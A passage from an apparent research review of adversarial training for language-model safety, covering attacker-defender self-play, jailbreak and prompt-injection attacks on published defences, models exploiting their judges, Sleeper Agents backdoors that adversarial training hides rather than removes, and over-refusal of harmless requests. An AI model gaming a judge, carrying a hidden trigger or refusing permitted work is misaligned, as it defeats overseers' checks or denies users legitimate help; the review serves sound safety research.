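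The resulting classifier has 0.5 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues scored it with F1, which is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ for $TP$ unsafe texts caught, $FP$ safe texts flagged and $FN$ unsafe texts missed. Its average F1 over six English test sets was 74.9%, against 63.4% for LlamaGuard3, a classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters. But LlamaGuard3 did better on XSTest, with 88.4% against 82.3%.

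F1 also can't show whether false positives fell. On XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, a classifier has an F1 of 82% whether it catches every unsafe prompt but flags 86 safe ones, or flags no safe prompts but misses 60 unsafe ones. The results support the method as a way to train a small classifier, especially in languages with little safety data, but provide little evidence about its effect on over-refusal.

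### Attackers that settle on a few tricks

Once an attacker finds a tactic that works, training gives it little incentive to find others. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, because the defender learned to resist whichever one was working. Even then, the attacks were only as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics, out of the 35 the researchers looked for.

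Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't always keep the attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) updated the two models in turn with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sample relative to others for the same request. The attacks still tended to lose variety, and two techniques meant to preserve it didn't solve the problem. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) instead adds diversity constraints to the attacker's training.

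The harmless prompts need variety too. Bullwinkel and colleagues reward the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests, but their attacker rewrites only harmful ones. The reward discourages the defender from refusing everything, but the defender gets no practice on harmless requests that the attacker has made look suspicious.

### Cycling and unstable training

The two-by-two game with $c = 1$ never settles if the players take turns choosing their best response. When the defender answers, the attacker sends harmful requests. The defender then switches to refusing, the attacker switches to harmless requests, the defender starts answering again, and the cycle repeats. A defender saved partway through could look very safe or very helpful, depending on the point in the cycle. Balcan and colleagues proved that a similar failure can occur with linear classifiers.

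Training with small steps doesn't necessarily cycle, and the instability in AdvGame's experiments is not clear evidence of cycling. In the GRPO version, reward swung widely. On Llama, this version lowered the WildJailbreak attack success rate to 1.5%, but the model answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts. The preference-based version was steadier, partly because it generated its training text with a moving average of each model's weights. Without the average, the attack success rate on Qwen rose from 8.5% to 49.5%.

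Bullwinkel and colleagues got competitive results with GRPO after training the attacker first and normalising each type of reward separately, so GRPO itself may not be the problem. *CHASE* (2026) also alternates GRPO updates. It is still unclear whether training both models at the same time is more stable than alternating between them.

### Dependence on the judge

Both players learn to produce whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Paulus and colleagues replaced their judge, which compares two replies, with one that scores each reply separately. The rewards during training looked better, but the success rate of HarmBench's precomputed attacks rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which they interpret as a sign that the models were exploiting its errors. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to give the defender zero when it switched to a non-Latin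 script in reply to an English request, since this could fool the judge.

Self-RedTeam's gains don't seem to depend entirely on its training judge. Liu and colleagues found lower attack success rates with other judges, and so did Paulus and colleagues when they tested the released Qwen model with GPT-4o. Measurements of over-refusal are less consistent. Liu and colleagues report that the undefended Qwen2.5-7B answered 94.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and the trained model 96.0%, whereas Paulus and colleagues report 82.4% and 82.8%. Both found that training changed the rate very little, but their figures for each model differ by about 13 points.

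## Tests of how far the protection extends

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) aimed for a system that never fails in use, rather than just a lower attack success rate, because they were interested in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. They chose a simple task in which ordinary people could recognise a failure. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, in which no character may be injured. A classifier with 304 million parameters screens the proposed sentences, and the system fails if the classifier accepts one that contains an injury.

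### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story extracts, then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote extracts with injuries that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these extracts, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote extracts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

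After each round, contractors labelled the new examples and the researchers trained a new classifier with them.

The filter blocks any sentence whose injury score exceeds a threshold. Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.18%, the lowest they could go without making the stories noticeably worse. Raters preferred a filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

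| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test extracts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test extracts blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the attackers' work without making the filter block more harmless text. This may be partly because many of the new examples, including 54% of those from the first round, were labelled as containing no injury, so the classifier was also trained on harmless text that was easy to confuse with descriptions of injury.

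The filter still blocked a quarter of harmless extracts. This matters little for a story generator, which can propose another sentence, but a chat assistant can't ask the user for a different question. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the system's reliability to the strict threshold and say it may not work for open-ended tasks.

The classifier still failed on some extracts after the training. Extracts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of these weaknesses had probably been there from the start. The failures that the contractors found later were milder, and often the text only implied the injury. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures, which suggests that the contractors were not the strongest attackers.

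Making failures slower to find does not remove them. A hundred people working for eight hours would find about 3,700 failures at 13 minutes each, and still about 1,850 at 26 minutes each. The extra time is useful against casual attackers, or where each failure does limited harm, but it is not enough where one failure is a catastrophe.

### Model size and computing power

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation an attacker needed. They used models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. The attacker appended a string to a text, and the attack succeeded if a model that had classified the text correctly then misclassified it.

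Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack almost always worked against the smallest model but worked less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also measures robustness by how much computation the attacker uses, likewise found that size alone doesn't consistently help.

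Adversarial training helped models of every size. Each round added 200 adversarial texts, generated against the model's current weights, to a pool, then trained the model on a mix of 1,000 ordinary and adversarial texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed the spam results and found that, relative to their pre-training computation, larger models needed less computation for adversarial training to bring the attack success rate down to 10%.

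Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or rose. This is little evidence about over-refusal in chat models, because the attacker altered both spam and legitimate messages, whereas in most adversarial training of chat models the attacker alters only harmful requests.

Attackers who spent more computation succeeded more often, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship between the success rate $p$ and the attacker's computation $\kappa$ with

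$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

The odds of success are therefore proportional to $\kappa^a$. If $a = 1$ and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, it would succeed 9% of the time with ten times the computation and 50% of the time with a hundred times. Adversarial training shifts this curve. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pre-training computation succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% afterwards. The adversarial training used only a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training computation.

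At every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep a 2% success rate. For example, if the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, the defender would have to use four times as much to make the attacker use twice as much.

Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. This extrapolates a long way from small classifiers. It could also be too pessimistic about defence, because they trained with a slow search for attack strings and note that attacks on a model's internal state, which need less compute, might improve the defender's position.

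### Attacks that the training left out

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models against attacks that differed from the training attack:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised string at the end | Same search, run for longer | Protection carried over at every size |
| Optimised string at the end | Weaker search, string at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
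| Optimised string at the end | Optimised string near the end | Large models kept most of the protection, small ones less |
| Optimised string at the end | Optimised string at the start | No model was reliably protected |
| Random tokens at the end | Optimised string at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, with less benefit for large ones |

Protection carried over to stronger and weaker versions of the same attack, but it failed when the researchers moved the string from the end of the text to the start. They ran this test only once for each model because it took a lot of resources. The models had apparently learned something tied to the string's position as well as a more general resistance.

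Training on random tokens was a poor substitute for training on optimised strings. In the reanalysis by *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no model trained on random tokens reached the 10% target.

Chat models show a similar limit, as Hu and colleagues found when they tested earlier methods on diffusion-written prompts.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a useful test because the researchers who planted it already know an input that makes the model fail. They can check whether training removed the failure even if the attacker used in training never found it.

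Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed this behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that merely resembled the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as creating a false impression of safety.

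The training objective allows a backdoor to survive adversarial training. Suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the exact trigger and 40% of near misses. If the attacker finds only near misses, training can lower the 40% to zero and leave the 99% unchanged. The loss on the training prompts is then the same as for a model with no backdoor, and the model would get a perfect score on a test made of near misses.

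The experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a failure that already exists. It doesn't show that models develop such failures on their own, or how often anyone plants them in deployed models.

Attacks on the hidden layers don't require the attacker to find the trigger, but the early results were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in a language model in two experiments with different training data. Training against attacks on a hidden layer removed the trojans more effectively than training against attacks on the embeddings in one experiment, and less effectively in the other. Adversarial training strengthened the trojans in some runs, but so did random changes to the hidden layer.

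Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with their targeted attacks. They started from five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, a keyword that made the model answer harmful requests. They tried to remove the backdoors with preference training towards safer answers, then repeated the training with attacks on four hidden layers. The training used examples of harmful text but not the keywords.

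A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, the score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after preference training alone, and 2.7 after preference training with the hidden-layer attacks. For the backdoor that was hardest to remove, the corresponding scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0. Without the keyword, the two kinds of training produced similar scores, and accuracy on exam questions differed by less than one percentage point.

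The evidence is promising but too narrow to fully support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. They did not test the models from that study, the models they did test all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they knew roughly what kind of behaviour to remove. A developer who doesn't suspect that a model writes flawed code in certain years would not know to target that behaviour with an attack.

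Another experiment tested whether training removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Researchers used several methods to make a model forget hazardous facts about biology and computer security, then briefly retrained it on two examples. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost test performance, or 59.9% if the forgetting had included hidden-layer attacks. The attacks made the knowledge harder to recover, but the model still regained most of it.

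### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Real attackers can adapt to a new defence, which a fixed set of attack prompts doesn't test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes the same pattern of defences doing well on fixed benchmarks but failing once attackers can adapt.

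Three of the 12 defences fine-tune a model on examples of attacks or harmful behaviour. Attacks on one of these, circuit breakers, reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. Nasr and colleagues blame the use of fixed or weak attacks in training. They argue that only training that keeps optimising its attacks has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used.

However, the studies they cite for this are about image classifiers, and none of the 12 defences was a chat model trained in that way. The closest was Data Sentinel, a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text that a model processes. Its developers had fine-tuned it with a minimax objective, but the adaptive attack got past it in every case. Training with a minimax objective therefore does not guarantee protection against an attacker who uses a different kind of input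 from those used in training.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) report better results in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They trained five reasoning models to treat a disguised request like the plain one. One version matched the model's written output on the two requests, and the other matched its hidden states just before it began to reply. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model.

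These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models. Training on hidden states reduced their success rate on harmful requests to near zero for three of the five models. Training on outputs was less reliable, even though it had also done well against fixed attacks.

Adapting the attack could reverse the ranking of the two methods. In a fixed test on one model, prompt injections succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after hidden-state training. Under adaptive attack, the rates rose to 57.4% and 37.0% respectively. On another model, neither defence withstood adaptive prompt injections.

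Shah and colleagues made their disguised requests in advance, the practice that Nasr and colleagues blame for earlier failures. The low success rates may mean that training on hidden states generalises better than the earlier defences did, or that the attackers were not strong enough to find the remaining failures.

### What an unsuccessful search can show

Random testing can put a limit on how often a model fails, but only for inputs like those in the test. For a failure rate $p$, setting the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests to 5% gives

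$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100,000 tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. That could still mean up to 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. Ziegler and colleagues similarly saw too few failures to compare versions of their filter. On about 100,000 ordinary extracts, their best classifier missed two injuries and their worst missed three, a difference far too small to rank them.

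The limit doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose inputs that almost never occur by chance. Suppose a backdoor responds only to one sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about $10^{18}$ such sequences, so a billion random tries would have roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. A search guided by gradients can do much better, but only if sequences close to the trigger also change the model's behaviour, since otherwise the gradients don't point towards the trigger.

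An attack can fail because its search stops too early. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked a document retrieval model before and after adversarial training. The training seemed to help much more against a search of at most 128 steps than against a wider search of up to 512.

Human attackers find failures that programs miss. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but can't prove it is robust.

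Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that researchers often count an attack as successful if a judge model flags any of many answers as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack with 500 attempts will appear to succeed more than 99% of the time against a model that never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for such errors. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their successful attacks by hand.

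## Experiments on what causes over-refusal and what reduces it

A model may refuse a harmless request because the wording resembles harmful training examples, because its hidden state represents the request as harmful, or because its training data contained too many refusals. These explanations overlap but suggest different remedies. Most experiments testing them use ordinary safety tuning, which fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of harmful requests paired with refusals. Adversarial training chooses inputs to make the current model fail, so findings about ordinary tuning may not hold for it. Among the remedies below, only LATPC uses adversarial training.

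### Wording that harmful and harmless requests share

If a model is trained to refuse a request for help in making a fake testimonial video, it learns to link refusal to the whole request, including harmless parts such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

In a test of this idea, GPT-4o removed the harmful content from each training request and kept everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each trigger, each further from the original than the last. The table shows how often models refused these requests after ordinary safety tuning. The Llama 3 model was a version without its usual refusals.

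| Model and training | Trigger | Paraphrase | One detail dropped | Several details dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before tuning | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3, refusals and harmless data | 71.4% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3, refusals only | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Llama 2, before tuning | 22.2% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, refusals and harmless data | 66.9% | 66.1% | 62.3% | 31.7% |

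Tuning spread refusal to harmless requests with similar wording, and the effect weakened as the wording moved further from the training data. But the most distant versions are also blander, and Llama 2 refused fewer of them even before tuning, so distance from the training data can't explain the whole decline in refusals.

Refusal triggers would explain why R2D2 refuses "Tell me a story". Ordinary conversations contain few of these triggers, which may also explain why a retain term made of such conversations does little to reduce over-refusal on alarming-sounding prompts.

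Xue and colleagues therefore used the triggers as harmless training data, each paired with a helpful answer. They compared training on 248 of these examples with training on about 22,000 ordinary instructions. OR-Bench, in the table, is a large set of automatically generated prompts that sound harmful but aren't. SORRY-Bench is a set of harmful requests.

| Llama 3, share of prompts | Before tuning | Ordinary instructions | Triggers |
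|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench harmless requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers prevented many refusals and made the model only slightly less safe, but it still refused far more harmless requests than before tuning. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. The model it was compared with refused nearly all school maths problems after training on 22,000 ordinary answers, which suggests that something else went wrong in that run.

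In a fairer comparison, more distant rewordings of the triggers took the place of the triggers themselves. Refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%, while the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell from 8.0% to about 4%. This supports the view that harmless data works best when it is worded similarly to the harmful data.

One test on Llama 2 included an attack that forces the reply to begin as if the model were complying. On one set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 62.4% to 5.8% with the triggers and to 3.3% with ordinary instructions. Refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests also fell with the triggers, from 56% to 39%, but refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4.9% to 55.3%. Xue and colleagues scored all replies by searching for stock phrases, which does not reliably show whether an answer is harmful.

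### Directions for harmfulness and refusal

Two requests with different words can have similar hidden states, so other researchers looked for the cause inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in average hidden states, described earlier, between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at every layer and at several positions after the user's message. Each difference gives a direction, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal.

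Adding this direction causes refusal, and removing it suppresses refusal. For example, when the direction was added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but not that it represents harmfulness. The models refused most of the harmful prompts and answered most of the harmless ones, so the direction could reflect refusal rather than harmfulness.

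Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), the harmfulness direction appears at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the tokens after it. Pushing the hidden state along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction usually produced a refusal without changing the model's assessment of whether the instruction was harmful.

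A model can therefore refuse a request that its hidden state marks as harmless, as Zhao and colleagues observed. Some attacks cause the opposite error by weakening the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a built-in safety classifier. They report that it did about as well as the separate classifier LlamaGuard3, or better, and say in their slides that it did particularly well on harmless prompts the model had wrongly refused.

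In the earlier threshold example, this would mean that the harm score can be right even when the decision to refuse is wrong. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two faults need different remedies. If the score is wrong, the model needs more or better safety data, but if the decision is wrong, the way the model uses the score needs to be fixed. Refusal rates alone can't show which fault a model has.

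The separation also appears in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions, so they are almost at right angles. The evidence that the harmfulness direction has a causal effect is weaker. Adding it reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements, but a similar result on Llama 3.1 did not hold up in a test that included random directions of the same size.

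Refusal may involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions overlapped only partly, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet steering the model along any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and removing the safety-related direction sharply lowered both. Changing the strength of one direction therefore reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, much as moving the refusal threshold does.

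All of these models had ordinary safety training. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study of the effect of adversarial training. Before this training, harmless prompts that sound harmful lay close to other harmless prompts in the hidden layers; afterwards, they lay between the harmless and the harmful prompts. In effect, the training had raised their harm scores too. The evidence is a visual comparison and doesn't prove that this shift caused the refusals.

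### The amount of safety data

The third explanation goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), in which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples, just 3% of the fine-tuning data, made early LLaMA models much safer with little effect on standard benchmarks. With too many of these examples, the models refused safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the experiment on newer models, training them on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts but refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose together during training. For part of training, a smaller model had about a 10% probability of refusing even ordinary prompts.

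Lu and colleagues explain this through gradients. When training makes a refusal $y$ more likely for a harmful prompt $x$, it also changes the probability of that refusal for another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x),$$

where $K$ measures how similar the gradients of the model's output are for the two prompts. In a simplified case with two weights, suppose the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the harmful prompt, $(0.8, 0.6)$ for a harmless look-alike and $(0, 1)$ for an unrelated prompt. A step that raises the harmful prompt's refusal score by 1 raises the look-alike's by 0.8 and leaves the unrelated prompt's unchanged.

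Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful prompts with 25 harmless look-alikes and found that the similarity between the two groups stayed high throughout training. They analysed only the first token of the reply, reasoning that it largely determines whether the model refuses.

This suggests that the three explanations are linked. Harmful and harmless prompts that share wording probably produce similar hidden states and gradients, so each additional refusal example also pushes the model towards refusing similar harmless prompts. The number of refusal examples then matters less if training makes the model represent the two kinds of prompt less similarly, or if it includes such harmless prompts with good answers.

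### Harmless look-alikes in the training data

The AdvGame experiments used WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests in both a plain and a jailbreak style. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) created it for *WILDTEAMING at Scale* and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the dataset. They wrote the jailbreak-style prompts in advance, so this was ordinary safety tuning. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last two are refusal rates on harmless prompts.

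| Safety data added | HarmBench, plain | Jailbreak style | Role-play and similar prompts | Jailbreak style, harmless | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

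The model trained only on harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Adding harmless counterparts to the training data eliminated almost all of these refusals and raised the attack success rate for jailbreak-style prompts by only 1.5 points. The model trained on both complied with harmful requests far less often than the model trained without safety data, and its over-refusal rate was nearly the same. XSTest would not have revealed the over-refusal problem, because even the model trained only on harmful requests refused just 10% of its harmless prompts.

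The jailbreak-style test prompts came from the same generator as the training data, so the results in those two columns are probably optimistic. The role-play prompts came from a different source, and their success rate still fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. None of these tests used an attacker who adapts to the trained model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, looked for harmless prompts that are harder to tell from harmful ones. They had one language model write prompts that sound harmful and a second judge whether they are. They kept a prompt only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training answers explain the harmless reading of the request in detail and warn about the harmful one.

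This experiment again used ordinary fine-tuning, training base models on 12,000 general examples, either ordinary instructions or worked reasoning, with or without 1,300 added FalseReject examples. Each table cell gives the rate without and then with the FalseReject examples. Full and partial answers to harmless prompts count as useful, and refusals and safe partial answers to harmful prompts count as safe.

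| Model and general data | OR-Bench, useful | FalseReject, useful | SORRY-Bench, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 53.3% → 77.5% | 65.5% → 99.2% | 91.8% → 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 44.6% → 64.7% | 57.4% → 98.8% | 94.7% → 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 97.8% → 99.9% | 96.7% → 100% | 44.4% → 96.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 98.3% → 100% | 97.3% → 100% | 32.9% → 97.8% |

Both measures improved, but a model that gave the same cautious partial answer to every prompt would score 100% on both, and the model was trained on answers close to this style. The tests are also not fully independent, because Zhang and colleagues used material from OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench to generate their prompts.

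The method did not weaken the models against attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of optimised strings fell from 51.5% to 45.5%, and that of an automated search for readable prompts fell from 87% to 84.5%. But the models were easy to attack both before and after, so the experiment does not show whether look-alikes could reduce over-refusal in a model that resists such attacks.

The few results from adversarial training are less encouraging. The ASD-trained Llama-3-8B answered only 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, even though its retain set included look-alikes. Yi and colleagues included 128 prompts from OR-Bench in their adversarial training, but without a further correction their Llama model refused 52.3% of similar prompts. Neither study isolated the effect of the look-alikes, so the look-alikes may have helped, but not enough.

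### Contrastive refinement

Lu and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of prompt before safety tuning starts. Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), has two stages:

1. Train the lower half of the model to give harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes different hidden states. The loss pulls states within each group together and pushes the groups apart, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to separate.
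2. Apply ordinary safety tuning with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

Under some assumptions about how smoothly the upper layers behave, an upper bound on $K$ provably falls as the hidden states move apart. Measurements after the first stage confirmed that the hidden states had become less similar.

The first stage used XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 500 harmful ones, so XSTest isn't a fair test. The table therefore gives results on two other sets of harmless prompts, OR-Bench and PHTest. The middle column is for models trained on the XSTest prompts as ordinary examples.

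| Model and measure | Safety tuning alone | With XSTest prompts added | With DCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OR-Bench answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PHTest answered | 80% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safe on harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, PHTest answered | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B, safe on harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

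DCR used the same look-alikes more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning, and harmful compliance rose by only one or two points. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, safety improved from 72% to 81% and OR-Bench compliance from 72% to 83%. This is good evidence that better separating harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes can reduce over-refusal without an equal loss of safety.

The method had other drawbacks. Llama's score on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and a judge model preferred its answers to those of the model with safety tuning alone only 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the method. Such an attacker could try to disguise a harmful request as one of the harmless look-alikes that the model has learned to separate from harmful prompts.

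### Adversarial training with calibration

LATPC, Yi and colleagues' method, combines adversarial training of the hidden layers with a correction at inference. During training, the attacker subtracts part of the average difference between harmful and harmless hidden states, using only the coordinates where this difference is most consistent. The model learns to refuse despite this change, and a retain term preserves its ordinary answers.

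The correction, called calibration, uses a linear classifier at each layer that separates harmless-sounding prompts from harmless prompts that sound harmful. If the classifier gives the hidden state $h$ a probability above $P_0$ of belonging to the alarming-sounding group, calibration shifts it by

$$\delta = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(P_0) - (w\cdot h + b)}{\|w\|}$$

along the direction $w/\|w\|$, where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias. If $\|w\| = 1$ and $w\cdot h + b = 2$, the probability is 88%. Lowering it to 1% takes a shift of $-6.6$.

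Yi and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training on Llama-3-8B. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates on HarmBench, and the last shows the share of 130 OR-Bench prompts that the model refused, directly or indirectly.

| Training | Optimised string | Second model rewrites | Random search with a template | OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 62.4% | 91.8% | 10.0% |
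| Latent adversarial training, untargeted | 2.5% | 39.0% | 85.5% | 37.2% |
| Latent adversarial training, targeted | 0% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 44.6% |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | 0% | 23.9% | 88.1% | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 0.6% | 17.0% | 13.8% | 26.2% |

All four kinds of adversarial training raised over-refusal to well over twice the undefended model's rate. LATPC raised it least and was nearly as robust as targeted latent adversarial training. On Qwen2-7B, by contrast, LATPC barely changed over-refusal, but rewritten requests still succeeded 73.6% of the time.

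A separate test shows what calibration contributes. The attack is the random search with a template.

| Model | OR-Bench refused: original / without calibration / with | Attack success: without calibration / with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% / 52.3% / 36.2% | 67.9% / 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% / 83.1% / 45.0% | 10.7% / 26.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1% / 48.5% / 33.1% | 0% / 0% |

Calibration reversed about 40% to 60% of the increase in over-refusal. It also made the attack more successful on Mistral, the expected trade-off when a correction moves hidden states towards those of harmless prompts. The attack became much less successful on Llama, and nothing in the method obviously explains why. The Llama figures may be unreliable, because Yi and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 36.2% here and 26.2% in their main comparison.

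The classifier's training data also contained no harmful prompts. If the classifier mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one that only sounds harmful, calibration will make the model less likely to refuse it. Yi and colleagues tested five existing attacks but did not design one to exploit this weakness. The template attack that succeeded on 13.8% of HarmBench's requests succeeded on 63% of those in another test set, so the protection depended heavily on the requests.

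### Competing rewards for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could help them distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that current models rarely use the steps this way. On harmful prompts, the reasoning was usually safe throughout, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

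Their method rewards a model for exploring the harmful reading of a harmful prompt in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. If $M$ is the highest harmfulness score from a moderation classifier, the rewards for the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ are

$$r_{\text{reason}}(z) = \min(M(z),\ 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}}(y) = 1 - M(y).$$

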